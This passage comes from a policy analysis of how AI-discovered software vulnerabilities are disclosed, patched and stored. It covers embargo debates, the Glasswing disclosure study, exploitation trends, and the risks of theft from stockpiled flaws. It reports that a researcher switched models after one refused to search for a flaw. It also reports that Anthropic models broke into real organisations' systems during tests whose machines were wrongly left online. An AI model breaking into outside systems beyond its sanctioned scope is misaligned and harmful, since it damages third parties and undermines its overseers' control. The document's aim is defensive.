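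Anthropic's own numbers also support this, since some of its confirmed findings were bugs that other people had already reported. A second discovery can also end an embargo. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* describes a Linux flaw that became public early because a second finder discovered it. The flaw allowed local privilege escalation, in which someone with an ordinary account on a machine gains more control than they should have.

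### Should everyone assume the secret is out?

Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, raised this question on oss-security, a public mailing list for people who handle flaws in open-source software. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (28 April 2026), he wrote that he was sorely tempted to assume others could trivially discover any flaw found with a language model, and to stop handling such flaws under embargo.

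Besides the number of reports, Stanley was worried about leaks through the models themselves. Companies that run AI services may train new models on what users type. If a researcher discusses a secret flaw with a chatbot, a later version might help a stranger find it. He therefore thought people should not use AI to write patches for flaws under embargo.

Greg Dahlman (2026) replied that this risk was small, because the list's rules limit embargoes to 14 days and training a large model takes much longer. His argument is probably right for a flaw kept secret for two weeks, but it doesn't apply to one that sits in a backlog for most of a year. An AI developer can at least keep its own findings out of its training data.

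Dahlman's main objection was that dropping the embargo would not get anything fixed sooner. AI has made flaws much easier to find but not equally easy to fix, and each public alarm interrupts already busy maintainers. iTnews reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, agreed with him.

Another participant, Lucas Holt, asked that anyone who publishes a flaw at least use their AI to write a possible patch. Stanley agreed, but said his projects' procedures were already "bursting at the seams" with reports that they were trying to manage in private. In May a contributor using the name ROI AI (2026) called publishing such flaws absurd, because it helps attackers and puts maintainers under more time pressure.

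Even if Stanley's assumption is right, an embargo can still be useful. Suppose two other researchers and one criminal gang already know about the flaw in the compression library. Publishing it before there is a patch would reveal it to every other gang too. But the assumption is a reason to act quickly, so the developer should report the flaw the same day, the volunteers should treat it as urgent, and nobody should ask for a long embargo.

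Linux may be an exception. It has many skilled developers who work in public, and an open report lets the next person see that someone has already found the bug. For minor flaws, avoiding that duplicate work could well be worth the risk of reporting openly. The two volunteers would gain much less from an open report, because they have nobody else to help them write the patch.

### Cheap finds and costly ones

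The Linux rule treats all AI findings alike, which is simple but too crude for a company estimating how long a flaw will stay secret. Dahlman asked whether someone had found the flaw by running a small free model on a Mac Mini, or whether Anthropic had spent tens of thousands of dollars searching for it.

If a model finds a flaw in a fraction q of its runs, the chance of finding it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding the flaw, a model needs about 59 runs if the flaw turns up in one run out of 20, and about 3,000 if it turns up in one out of 1,000. Anthropic's thousand runs over OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total, or under $20 each. At $20 a run, the easier flaw would cost about $1,200 to find and the harder one about $60,000.

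An amateur might not pay $60,000, but a successful criminal gang could, and for an intelligence agency the sum is trivial. High cost therefore protects a secret flaw much better from casual searchers than from the attackers an AI developer should fear most. Attackers still have to choose the right program to search, which helps keep a flaw secret if the software is obscure, but not much if it is a library used in phones and web servers everywhere.

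Nobody can buy access to an unreleased model, so if only such a model can find a flaw, others are less likely to find it soon. But Mythos Preview lost its lead in AISI's tests within eight months, so such a lead probably doesn't last long. OpenAI and Anthropic were both using unreleased models when they found weaknesses in encryption, so a laboratory can't assume that it is the only one with a model this capable, even before release.

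The table gives rough starting assumptions for widely used software. They are judgements based on this evidence, not measured rates.

| How the developer found the flaw | Who could repeat the search | What to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Free model, ordinary computer | Almost anyone | Somebody else already has it |
| Public model, a few runs | Any customer | Somebody else will have it within days or weeks |
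| Public model, thousands of runs | Companies, large criminal gangs, governments | A determined attacker could have it within weeks |
| Unreleased model, after public models have failed | Rival laboratories, perhaps a few governments | The secret may last until a comparable model appears |

A developer can estimate whether someone else will soon find a flaw by testing whether public models can find it. Before relying on secrecy, it should give several of them the same code, with no hint about where the flaw is. If a cheap model finds it, the developer no longer has a reason to delay disclosure. If none does, the developer should repeat the test whenever a better model comes out. That result is only moderately reassuring, since an attacker may have better tools or more patience.

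The same test would update the 2017 rates. Suppose an unreleased model finds 1,000 flaws in a set of programs, a rival's model finds 800, and 400 are on both lists. The rival's model has rediscovered 40% of the flaws the first model found. If the two models searched independently, the programs would contain about 1,000 × 800 ÷ 400, or 2,000, flaws that such models can find. Similar models probably miss the same flaws, so the real total would be higher. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could run this comparison on old versions of programs, using flaws that maintainers have since patched, and publish the overlap without putting anyone at risk. They would have to make sure that the models had not learned about those flaws in training.

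## Does prompt reporting get flaws fixed before attackers use them?

Reporting a flaw quickly doesn't protect users until the maintainer writes a patch and they install it. Before then, attackers can exploit the flaw if they find it themselves or work it out from the patch.

### Two delays

Anthropic's average wait for a patch to a serious open-source bug was two weeks, but commercial vendors are often much slower. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors, records when it reports each flaw and when the vendor fixes it. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) used these records to study the large American companies that later joined Project Glasswing. Before April 2026, these companies typically took about 110 days to fix a flaw, and they fixed only 28% of flaws within 90 days.

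The fix then has to reach people's machines. Linux distributions such as Debian and Ubuntu typically shipped fixes for these companies' flaws within a day of publication, but about one in six fixes was still missing after 90 days. Once a distribution ships a fix, the owner of each machine still has to install it. Mosk had no data on installation, and Anthropic's dashboard counts patches but not how many people use them.

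An example with invented figures throughout shows how the two delays interact. Suppose the volunteers who maintain the compression library need 14 days to write a patch, half of the unpatched machines install it each week, and attackers can exploit the flaw from the day the patch appears. The table gives the average number of days on which attackers could break into a machine.

| How easily attackers find the flaw | Before the patch, if reported at once | Before the patch, if reported after 90 days | After the patch |
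|---|---|---|---|
| Hard: 20% chance in a year | 0.06 | 3 | 10 |
| Easy: 50% chance in a month | 2 | 65 | 10 |

For the hard flaw, slow installation does more damage than a slow report. Delaying the report by 90 days would add three days of exposure, but if users spent the delay preparing to install the patch twice as fast, they would avoid five days. For the easy flaw, no plausible increase in installation speed could make up for the delay.

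### The Glasswing study

Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, used Project Glasswing to measure what happens when companies suddenly become much better at finding flaws in their own software. The study follows 13 companies with access to Mythos Preview: the 11 launch partners, Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. It compares them mainly with 267 Chinese companies, which couldn't get the model because Anthropic bars companies under Chinese control from using its products.

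The data cover 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026. All but 720 come from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a public register that gives each disclosed flaw an identifier. Those 720 appeared only in China's national database. The main comparison is between the six months before April 2026 and the six months starting that April.

Mosk uses a method called difference-in-differences, assuming that without the model both groups' disclosures would have grown at the same rate and attributing any extra growth among the Glasswing companies to access. The equation is log(1 + N) = a + d + βG, where N is the number of flaws in a company's products published in a month, a is the company's usual level, and d is the effect of whatever influenced all the companies that month. G is 1 for a Glasswing company that has access and 0 otherwise, so β measures the effect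 of access. Mosk estimates β at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.19, access raised disclosures by about 120%, or roughly 36 extra flaws a month at a company that used to average 29.

Disclosures of high-impact flaws also rose, to about two and a half times their earlier level. The extra flaws were probably new discoveries, because the median time between reserving an identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22. That time would have risen if companies had been clearing out old reports.

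Patching kept pace with reports, at least for the flaws Mosk could see. Relative to other vendors, Glasswing companies became no slower at fixing flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, and the margin of error rules out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions also shipped fixes about as fast as before. But these records include only flaws fixed by October, so they leave out any reports still waiting for a fix.

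Several checks support the main result. When Mosk pretended the launch had happened a year earlier, the effect disappeared. Dropping any one company left β between 0.69 and 0.87. China requires vendors to report flaws to the government within two days, so a quiet tightening of its rules could have distorted the comparison. But Chinese vendors published more of their own flaws after the launch, about 62 a month, up from 46.

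Other checks suggest a smaller effect. The Glasswing companies' disclosures rose by only about 40% relative to those of 26 large companies outside China, over a period that ended in May, and the statistical evidence was weaker. Anthropic had also released a strong public model, Claude Opus 4.6, in February. Allowing for a separate jump in that month cuts the estimated effect of Mythos from 120% to about 63%. Access very probably increased disclosures, but the 120% estimate is quite uncertain.

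After the launch, outside researchers who had previously searched only Glasswing companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other vendors outside China. An earlier trend may explain part of the fall. If researchers did shift their attention, other software gets more scrutiny and its maintainers have more reports to deal with.

### Did attackers use the extra flaws?

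Mosk used catalogues of exploited flaws kept by CISA and VulnCheck to date attacks. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of flaws in the Glasswing companies' software within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the share for Chinese companies.

The number of exploited flaws hardly changed, at about 6.5 a month across all the Glasswing companies, so the drop in the share exploited does not reflect a fall in attacks. If attackers exploit 6 flaws out of 400 in one month and 6 out of 1,000 in a later one, the share drops from 1.5% to 0.6% but there are just as many attacks.

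The companies mostly published flaws that attackers had not been using, and attackers don't seem to have started using them afterwards. That is encouraging, because the extra flaws looked as dangerous as earlier ones on a standard scoring system, and the number with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds. It doesn't show that the model prevented attacks, because the number of flaws that attackers exploited before publication did not clearly fall. Mosk thinks any such benefit would take longer to appear, since attackers had probably prepared most of that period's exploits before April.

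The numbers are also small. Mosk concludes that they rule out a doubling of attacks. This is true of flaws exploited within three months of publication, where the 95% margin of error runs from a fall of about two-thirds to a rise of nearly 40%. For flaws that attackers exploited only after publication, the margin is wide enough to include a doubling. The comparison also stops with flaws published in May, before the largest wave of disclosures. Microsoft averaged about 178 a month in April and May, and 592 a month from June to September.

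An AI developer that reports flaws in other people's software will find it harder to get them fixed than these companies did, because Microsoft and Google own most of the code they search and employ large security teams to fix it. The Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, published 13 flaws a month in April and May but only 9.5 a month from June to September, close to its earlier average of 8.9. Even the big companies probably have a backlog, since Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month.

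### More attacks on flaws that already have a patch

Across all software, attackers are exploiting more flaws than they did last year, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that attackers exploited an average of 18 flaws a month in the first eight months of 2026, up from 10.5 a month in 2025. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

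Most of the increase came from flaws that already had a patch. In an earlier report, Google Threat Intelligence Group defined a zero-day as a flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was public, which can include flaws the vendor already knew about. Zero-days rose from 8 a month to 11. By subtraction, exploited flaws that already had a patch rose from about 2.5 a month to 7. August had an unusual 22 zero-days, but one month is too little to show whether a trend had started.

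Users may have little time to protect themselves once a flaw is made public. An AI agent built by Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of public disclosure, and five more were doing so within a week, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare old and new versions of a program, because this is easier than finding a new flaw.

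AI-found flaws may also be more attractive to attackers. Google judged that half of them let an attacker run commands on a machine remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. It attributes much of the difference to researchers using their agents to search critical software. It regards confirmed attacks on AI-found flaws as an early sign rather than an established trend.

Google's figures have no comparison group, so they can't show that AI or faster disclosure caused the rise. They also don't contradict Mosk, who asked whether the Glasswing companies did worse than similar companies, not whether attacks rose everywhere. But they suggest that for many users the dangerous period now begins when the patch comes out. A hospital that installs updates once a month would have been exposed to all six groups attacking BeyondTrust's software.

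### Reports that have not produced patches

Anthropic's open-source programme is a better guide to what happens when an outsider reports flaws to volunteers. The table's May and November totals come from Anthropic's dashboard, and its August figures come from *Policy Pulse*.

| Date in 2026 | Reported to maintainers | Known to be patched | Share patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
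| Late August | 2,300 | 421 | 18% |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch fell in the autumn because Anthropic reported flaws much faster than maintainers patched them. Maintainers have had little time to fix the most recently reported flaws, but even if all 629 patches were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, more than 60% of those older flaws would still have no known patch after five months.

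In May, SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic had explained the low number of patches partly by saying that the 90-day window was still in its early days and that it was probably missing some fixes. The window has now closed for those reports, though Anthropic may still be missing fixes. Some reports were surely mistaken, since 3,225 of the 5,087 went out without an outside check. Maintainers had not acknowledged about 1,450.

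VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher, counting only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger. It found 15 added since early September, while the dashboard's totals imply about 200 new patches over roughly the same period. The ledger gives fuller details of a flaw only when its disclosure period ends. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) found that part of VulnCheck's criticism rests on a misreading of Anthropic's figures, and noted that those figures leave out flaws the partners quietly fix in their own products.

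VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But the number could equally be low because maintainers fixed most of these flaws before attackers noticed them. Neither explanation covers the thousands of reported flaws that still have no patch.

### When a rumour is enough

Attackers may not need a patch to study. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the compiler for the programming language OCaml, described a case in which developers shared a security patch for public discussion. Within about ten minutes, his website was receiving requests that seemed to test for the same kind of flaw, according to Willison (2026).

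Madhavapeddy then tried the search himself and found that his AI agents could locate the flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). One model, Claude Fable, refused the task, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro. He could have exploited the flaw well before the public patch was available.

This was one expert working on software he knows well. Automated scanners probe websites all the time, so the timing of the requests suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. The agents' success is harder to dismiss, because a model can learn from even a vague description which part of a program to read and what kind of mistake to look for, which removes most of the searching.

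That makes long embargoes riskier. Over ten weeks, developers discuss a flaw, test fixes and tell partners to expect an update, and any of these can reveal what they are working on. The PHP rumours began only two days before the planned release. If a similar rumour had started in the third week, attackers with a capable agent might have had nearly two months to exploit the flaw.

It also makes early publication riskier. An advisory for a flaw with no patch gives every attacker a much better clue than a rumour would. Publishing the patch creates a similar risk for people who can't install it yet. Anthropic waits 30 days after a patch before giving full technical details, which still helps against less capable attackers but offers little protection from anyone who can give the old and new code to a strong model.

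The best response is for maintainers to write and test the fix in private, release it soon without announcing it in advance, and make the update as easy to install as possible. A reader's summary on Schneier's blog lists similar proposals from Madhavapeddy: private development, continuous releases, and having the networks that deliver websites block attacks while users update. Open-source projects rely on strangers to spot mistakes in new code, so private development could let more mistakes through. A small project could reduce this risk by inviting a few trusted reviewers and keeping the code private only until the release.

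### Pacing reports

Short embargoes are hard to achieve if maintainers have more reports than they can handle. Nick Craig-Wood maintains rclone, an open-source tool for copying files. Willison quotes him as saying that the project received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in one month this summer. About three-quarters contained something that needed attention. He also said that GitHub used to assign a public identifier to a flaw in two or three days but was now taking three or four weeks, so he had to release fixes without one.

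Anthropic's answer is to report flaws in stages, at a pace it tries to agree with each project. This would clearly protect users if, for example, a project could fix two flaws a week and Anthropic had found 40 serious ones. Sending all 40 at once would get none of them fixed sooner than sending two a week in the same order, and it would start all 40 publication deadlines together. Under the 30-day limit that takes effect in January, the maintainers would have fixed about nine when the deadline arrived for the other 31.

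Pacing reports doesn't help when the AI developer can't keep up with reporting. Anthropic and its partners lack the capacity to report some confirmed flaws, which maintainers might have had time to fix. Others may find these flaws first. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in Anthropic's ledger in early September and more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so late record-keeping probably explains part of the jump, but VulnCheck had warned that flaws left in a queue would become duplicates.

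In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which sends reports written by its models to open-source projects that ask for them, without having its own reviewers check them first, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*. This is faster, but the maintainers have to do the checking. VulnCheck found that of 34 published reports about curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, the project had rejected 19 as not being security flaws, had confirmed six as low severity and was still assessing nine. A larger share of reports may be valid for other projects, since people have searched curl's code for years. Maintainers should choose which kind of report they get, and a project run by two volunteers might sensibly prefer to wait for a checked one.

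If some flaws have to wait, the order in which the developer reports them matters a great deal. Suppose a project fixes one flaw a week and ten are waiting, and the eighth one found is by far the most dangerous. If the developer sends them in the order it found them, the dangerous flaw remains unfixed for eight weeks. If it sends the most severe first, that flaw is fixed in one week, and the seven found before it each wait a week longer. If each week unfixed counts as 50 points of risk for the dangerous flaw and one point for each of the others, the total is 447 points in order of discovery and 104 in order of severity.

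Reporting flaws in the order they were found is simple and leaves the developer little room for favouritism, such as moving flaws in a rival's software down the list. But a flaw that has gone unnoticed by others for months is probably harder to find than a newly found one, so this order tends to delay reports of the flaws that somebody else is most likely to rediscover soon.

Besides its severity, a flaw's urgency depends on how easily attackers can find it and how many machines run the software, which a body such as Gold Eagle might know better than the developer. If the maintainers can fix only one flaw at a time, they reduce the total risk most by dividing each flaw's weekly danger by the weeks it takes to repair, and starting with the highest result. A flaw with a weekly danger of 10 that takes one week to repair (10 ÷ 1 = 10) should come before one with a weekly danger of 50 that takes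 ten weeks (50 ÷ 10 = 5).

That rule is for repairs, and the developer shouldn't use it to delay reporting a severe flaw. The maintainers may be able to switch off a feature or publish a temporary workaround long before they finish the patch. Anthropic's policy exempts flaws from pacing only once attackers are using them, which is too late for the first victims. It should also exempt any critical flaw that a publicly available model can find.

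Less serious flaws shouldn't wait indefinitely behind a steady supply of critical ones, because attackers sometimes combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. The developer could set a maximum wait of, say, 60 days. It should also tell each project privately how many findings are waiting and how severe the worst one is, since maintainers can't sensibly agree to a pace without knowing what is in the queue.

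## Can a store of unpatched flaws be kept secure?

While a flaw waits in a developer's queue, its description is stored on the developer's computers, where a thief might copy it. A company can therefore build up a stockpile worth stealing without deciding to keep any flaws.

### How the store grows

The size of the store depends on how fast a company finds flaws and how long each one stays unpatched. If the company confirms 200 flaws a week and each remains unpatched for ten weeks on average, the store levels off at about 2,000. Cutting the average to five weeks would by itself halve the number a thief could steal.

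Anthropic's store of suspected flaws has kept growing. VulnCheck (2026) put the number at 26,153 in late July, and by 2 November the company's own count had grown by almost 12,000. That is about 850 more a week, roughly four times as many as the company was reporting to maintainers. In June, VulnCheck had estimated that the backlog would take about 2.4 years to clear at the pace then. No outside reviewer has checked most of the suspected flaws, but a thief with a capable model could sort the real ones from the false alarms.

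The developer still has its own copy of a flaw's details, along with its logs, after it reports the flaw and even after the maintainer patches it. The Record describes how Anthropic reconstructs what its models did in tests, using transcripts of the commands a model ran, the responses it got and its own commentary. A similar transcript of a successful search for a flaw would be close to instructions for repeating the search.

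Customers can also leave lists of flaws with an AI company, as when a bank asks a model to look for weaknesses in its software. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that monitors business customers for misuse without retaining their data. This should keep some customers' flaws out of the store, but it presumably doesn't cover flaws that Anthropic finds in its own searches.

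| What the thief takes | What it provides | Work left for the thief |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked candidate | A place to look, or a false alarm | Confirm the flaw and write an exploit |
| Report to a maintainer | A confirmed flaw and steps to reproduce it | Turn the demonstration into an attack |
| Working exploit | A way into any unpatched machine | Choose a target |
| Transcript of a search | The method, including tricks that may work elsewhere | Pick out the useful steps |
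| Reporting schedule | Which flaws will stay open longest | Find the flaws themselves |

Other organisations also have copies, so a thief can target whichever holder has the worst security. The outside firms that review Anthropic's findings hold many of the same details, and Glasswing's partners can pass on what they find.

### EternalBlue

The NSA's loss of EternalBlue is the best-known case of harm from a stockpiled flaw. The exploit used a flaw in Windows file sharing to let an attacker run commands on another machine over a network without a password. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years, and that some officials had wondered whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep.

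In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing and offering for sale what it described as NSA hacking tools. The NSA knew it had lost EternalBlue and warned Microsoft, according to the Post. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. On 14 April, the Shadow Brokers published nearly 300 megabytes of material, including exploits for many versions of Windows and a program for launching them, according to an account quoted by Snopes (2017).

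WannaCry followed on 12 May. This ransomware, which locks a computer's files and demands payment, used EternalBlue to spread from machine to machine. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). Britain's National Health Service was not a specific target but cancelled more than 19,000 appointments and operations. The government's broad estimate of the cost to the health service was £92 million (Infosecurity Magazine, *WannaCry Cost NHS £92 Million*).

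On 27 June NotPetya spread from the servers of a Ukrainian software firm to companies around the world and disabled their computers. American prosecutors later charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* cites estimates of up to $10 billion in worldwide damage. A list of large victims reproduced by Zinio includes losses of $870 million at the drug company Merck, $400 million at FedEx and $300 million at the shipping company Maersk. The six companies on the list lost about $2.3 billion in total, so most of the $10 billion is an estimate of other victims' losses.

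In *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft of the NSA's exploit to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military, and asked governments to report flaws to vendors instead of stockpiling them. He also acknowledged that many computers were still unpatched two months after the update came out. Users' slowness doesn't excuse the NSA, because if it had told Microsoft five years earlier, many of those computers would have received the fix long before criminals had the exploit.

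Not all of NotPetya's damage can be blamed on the NSA. The attackers combined EternalBlue with Mimikatz, a tool that extracts passwords from a computer's memory, according to InsideHook. Those passwords also let NotPetya reach patched machines.

The NSA at least discovered the theft, and it had to warn only one vendor, Microsoft, which employed more than 3,500 security engineers. An AI developer whose store was stolen would have to warn hundreds of projects at once, many of them run by a few volunteers, and the thief would know about every flaw before most of the projects had read the warning.

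### Vault 7

The CIA did not notice when one of its own programmers stole its archive of hacking tools. Joshua Schulte wrote such tools for the agency and for a time administered one of the servers that held them. In April 2016, after a dispute with a colleague, he gave himself back access to a project from which managers had removed him. They caught this, warned him and ordered administrators' powers transferred to another division. But Schulte had secretly left an administrator session open, and on 20 April he used it to get into the backups, copy the entire archive, restore the network to its earlier state and delete hundreds of log files, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*.

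WikiLeaks began publishing the material as "Vault 7" on 7 March 2017, more than ten months later. The CIA learned of the theft only then. The Justice Department says the theft cost the agency hundreds of millions of dollars and immediately damaged its ability to spy.

A CIA task force found that one of the agency's units had not separated most of its tools from one another, that staff shared administrators' passwords and that users could access old data indefinitely. The unit had also not prepared to limit the damage if its tools leaked. TechTarget's *CIA unaware of Vault 7 theft until WikiLeaks dump* quotes the task force's admission that, if a hostile state had taken the data and kept quiet, "we might still be unaware of the loss". FCW's *Lax cybersecurity at CIA unit led to Vault 7 leaks* (2020) quotes another admission, that the agency had been too slow to put in place safeguards it knew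 it needed after breaches elsewhere in government.

Vault 7 is a more relevant warning for an AI company than EternalBlue. The task force said the CIA's unit valued creativity and collaboration above security. A research laboratory might easily do the same. Schulte's case also shows that restricting access is not enough, because he had been one of the people with authorized access. A thief who kept the flaws secret might have done more harm than WikiLeaks, because vendors at least learned from its publication that they had flaws to fix.

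### Microsoft's early-notice list

Information about flaws can also leak from organisations that receive it legitimately. Since 2008 Microsoft has told selected security companies about flaws before releasing patches, so the companies can prepare protections for their customers. Most members of this programme, MAPP, get 24 hours' notice, and a smaller vetted group gets up to two weeks, according to The Wire China (2025).

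*MAPP Update* (Wee, 2012) announced that Microsoft had expelled Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese member of its Active Protections Program (MAPP), for breaking a confidentiality agreement. In 2021 Microsoft suspected at least two other Chinese members of leaking details of flaws in its Exchange email software before a worldwide hacking campaign.

The 2025 case concerned SharePoint, which organisations use to store and share documents. A Vietnamese researcher demonstrated an attack on it at a hacking contest in Berlin in May. Babu's *Chinese hackers may have found SharePoint flaws via alert* reports that Microsoft notified MAPP's members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. The first attempts Microsoft saw to exploit the flaw came on the day of the last notice. Microsoft released a patch the next day, but it did not fully fix the problem, and hackers broke into more than 400 government agencies and companies,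 including the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons.

Dustin Childs, whose employer ran the contest, thought the most likely explanation was that someone in MAPP had used the notices to write the exploits. The dates fit this explanation but don't prove it. The attackers could have found the flaw themselves, or learned of it through Microsoft's use of engineers based in China, which ProPublica had highlighted. Microsoft said only that it had "multiple working theories on the cause".

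Microsoft no longer gives demonstration code to members of its early-notification programme in countries that make companies report flaws to the government. These members now get a general written description at the same time as the patch, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). Under China's two-day reporting rule, a member there could be legally required to report a flaw that its contract required it to keep secret.

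Microsoft bound its members by contract, reviewed them and had expelled one, but it still could not say publicly how the attackers had learned of the flaw. An AI developer that gives partners early notice should expect the same difficulty. It could send each partner a slightly different version of the demonstration code, so that it could trace a leaked copy to the partner that received it. This wouldn't identify a partner that rewrote the code before leaking it, which is a reason to leave the code out when a description is enough.

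### Security at the AI developers

There is no public record of anyone stealing a collection of unpatched flaws from an AI company. After Vault 7, that is only mildly reassuring. Several events in 2026 also exposed weak points, mostly at suppliers.

On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a small group on the chat service Discord gained access to it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group guessed the model's address using information about Anthropic's habits that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks, and The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

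David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also said that China must already have broken in, but his only evidence was how easily the Discord group had succeeded. His conclusion about a leak is sound, because Anthropic restricted the model to vetted organisations, yet a contractor's access and a guessed address were enough to get around this.

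In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests run by the security firm Irregular. The two companies had misunderstood each other and left the test machines connected to the internet, though the models had been told they were offline. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the earliest incident happened in April, and neither company knew of the open connection until extra monitoring revealed it. Anthropic says the machines were separate from its internal systems and customer data. But Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI and used it to find previously unknown flaws, so a break-in at one such firm might expose several laboratories' findings.

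*AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, October 2026) relays a report that AI agents reached Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. A developer can store the flaws its models find outside its business systems, but this helps only if staff never paste them into an ordinary email or document.

### The model or its findings?

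Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The Discord group's access was less serious because the model stayed on computers Anthropic could control, so Anthropic could in principle cut the group off.

Reports of software flaws are much easier to steal than a model's weights because the files are much smaller. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and 5,000 reports of 20 kilobytes each take up 100 megabytes. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, the weights would take about 22 hours to copy and the reports about eight seconds. A system that watches for unusually large transfers might stop the theft of the weights but miss the theft of the reports.

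A thief can also use stolen findings immediately, whereas searching for flaws with a stolen model takes time and expensive hardware. But the findings lose value as maintainers patch the flaws, and the developer can speed this up by warning everyone. A thief with a stolen model can keep finding flaws, including in software the developer never examined.

Suppose one thief steals 1,000 usable flaws, another steals a model that finds 100 a month, and patches remove a tenth of each thief's collection every month. The first thief has more usable flaws for the first six months, and the second has more after that. By then, other companies may have released models just as good, which would make the stolen one less of an advantage.

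For a developer with thousands of unpatched flaws, theft of the findings would probably be worse in the short run than theft of the model. Theft of the model is worse if the thief is a government with plenty of computing power and no comparable model of its own. A secret method for weakening encryption combines both dangers, because it may fit on a few pages and no quick patch can make it useless.

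### Keeping less, for less time

Strong security matters, but the surest way to protect a store of unpatched flaws is to keep it small. A 60-day limit on how long developers can wait before reporting a flaw would shrink the store and speed up repairs, especially if it covered every confirmed flaw. Reported flaws also stay in the store until someone patches them, so funding the maintainers who do that work helps protect the developer's store too.

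If nobody will review an unchecked candidate flaw for months, the developer could delete the details, keep only the name of the program, and run the search again when a reviewer is free. Repeating an easy search takes little computing, but reviewers should check early any candidates that took thousands of runs to find.

Developers should delete working exploits soon after the patch is released. The exploits are still dangerous at that point because many machines haven't installed the patch, as WannaCry showed. Engineers have reasons to keep them, such as checking that a later change to the program doesn't bring the flaw back, but a simple test that crashes the old version is usually enough for this and doesn't give anyone control of a machine. Developers also have to delete the copies in backups, where Schulte found the CIA's archive, and the transcripts, from which a model could rebuild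 the exploit.

AI developers could also reduce the risk of theft by sending maintainers less attack code. OpenAI's reports typically include steps to reproduce a flaw or a demonstration exploit where possible, and sometimes an environment to run it in. These help busy maintainers, and PHP's team treated an old bug as urgent only after seeing a working attack. But any exploit sent by email could be stolen from the recipient's mailbox. A reasonable compromise is to first send a test that triggers the crash, with an explanation, and then demonstrate the full attack on a call if the maintainer doubts that the flaw is serious.

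Each employee and AI agent should be able to open only the cases they are working on. Encrypting each finding with its own key would make a stolen backup useless without the keys, and would let the company erase every copy of a finding by destroying its key. Encryption does little against an employee who is entitled to read the file, so the company also needs to require a second person's approval for bulk copying and keep its access logs on a system that its administrators can't alter.

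Schneier's complaint that outsiders can't check Anthropic's figures currently applies to its security too. The company's ledger of hashes doesn't show who has read a finding or whether anyone deleted the exploit. An auditor could examine the access logs, try to break in and publish a general verdict without needing to read the flaws. The auditor could also plant a few false flaws that point to decoy servers, and an attack on a decoy would suggest that someone had stolen the list.

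The developer should also prepare for a theft, which the CIA failed to do. It could keep a current contact, a draft warning and any temporary workaround for every project with an unpatched flaw, so that it could send all the warnings within a day.

### One database or many?

A government clearinghouse for every laboratory's findings could spend more on guarding them than a small company can. Whether the findings would be more secure depends largely on what the laboratories do with their own copies.

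Suppose five laboratories each hold 2,000 different flaws, and each has a 5% chance each year of having its store stolen. On average, thieves take 500 flaws a year. If the laboratories move all 10,000 to one database with the same 5% risk, the average is still 500. The chance of at least one theft in a year falls from about 23% to 5%, but one theft would expose all 10,000 flaws, and maintainers would have to deal with them all urgently in the same week. If the laboratories also keep their own copies, the average number of flaws stolen almost doubles, to 975.

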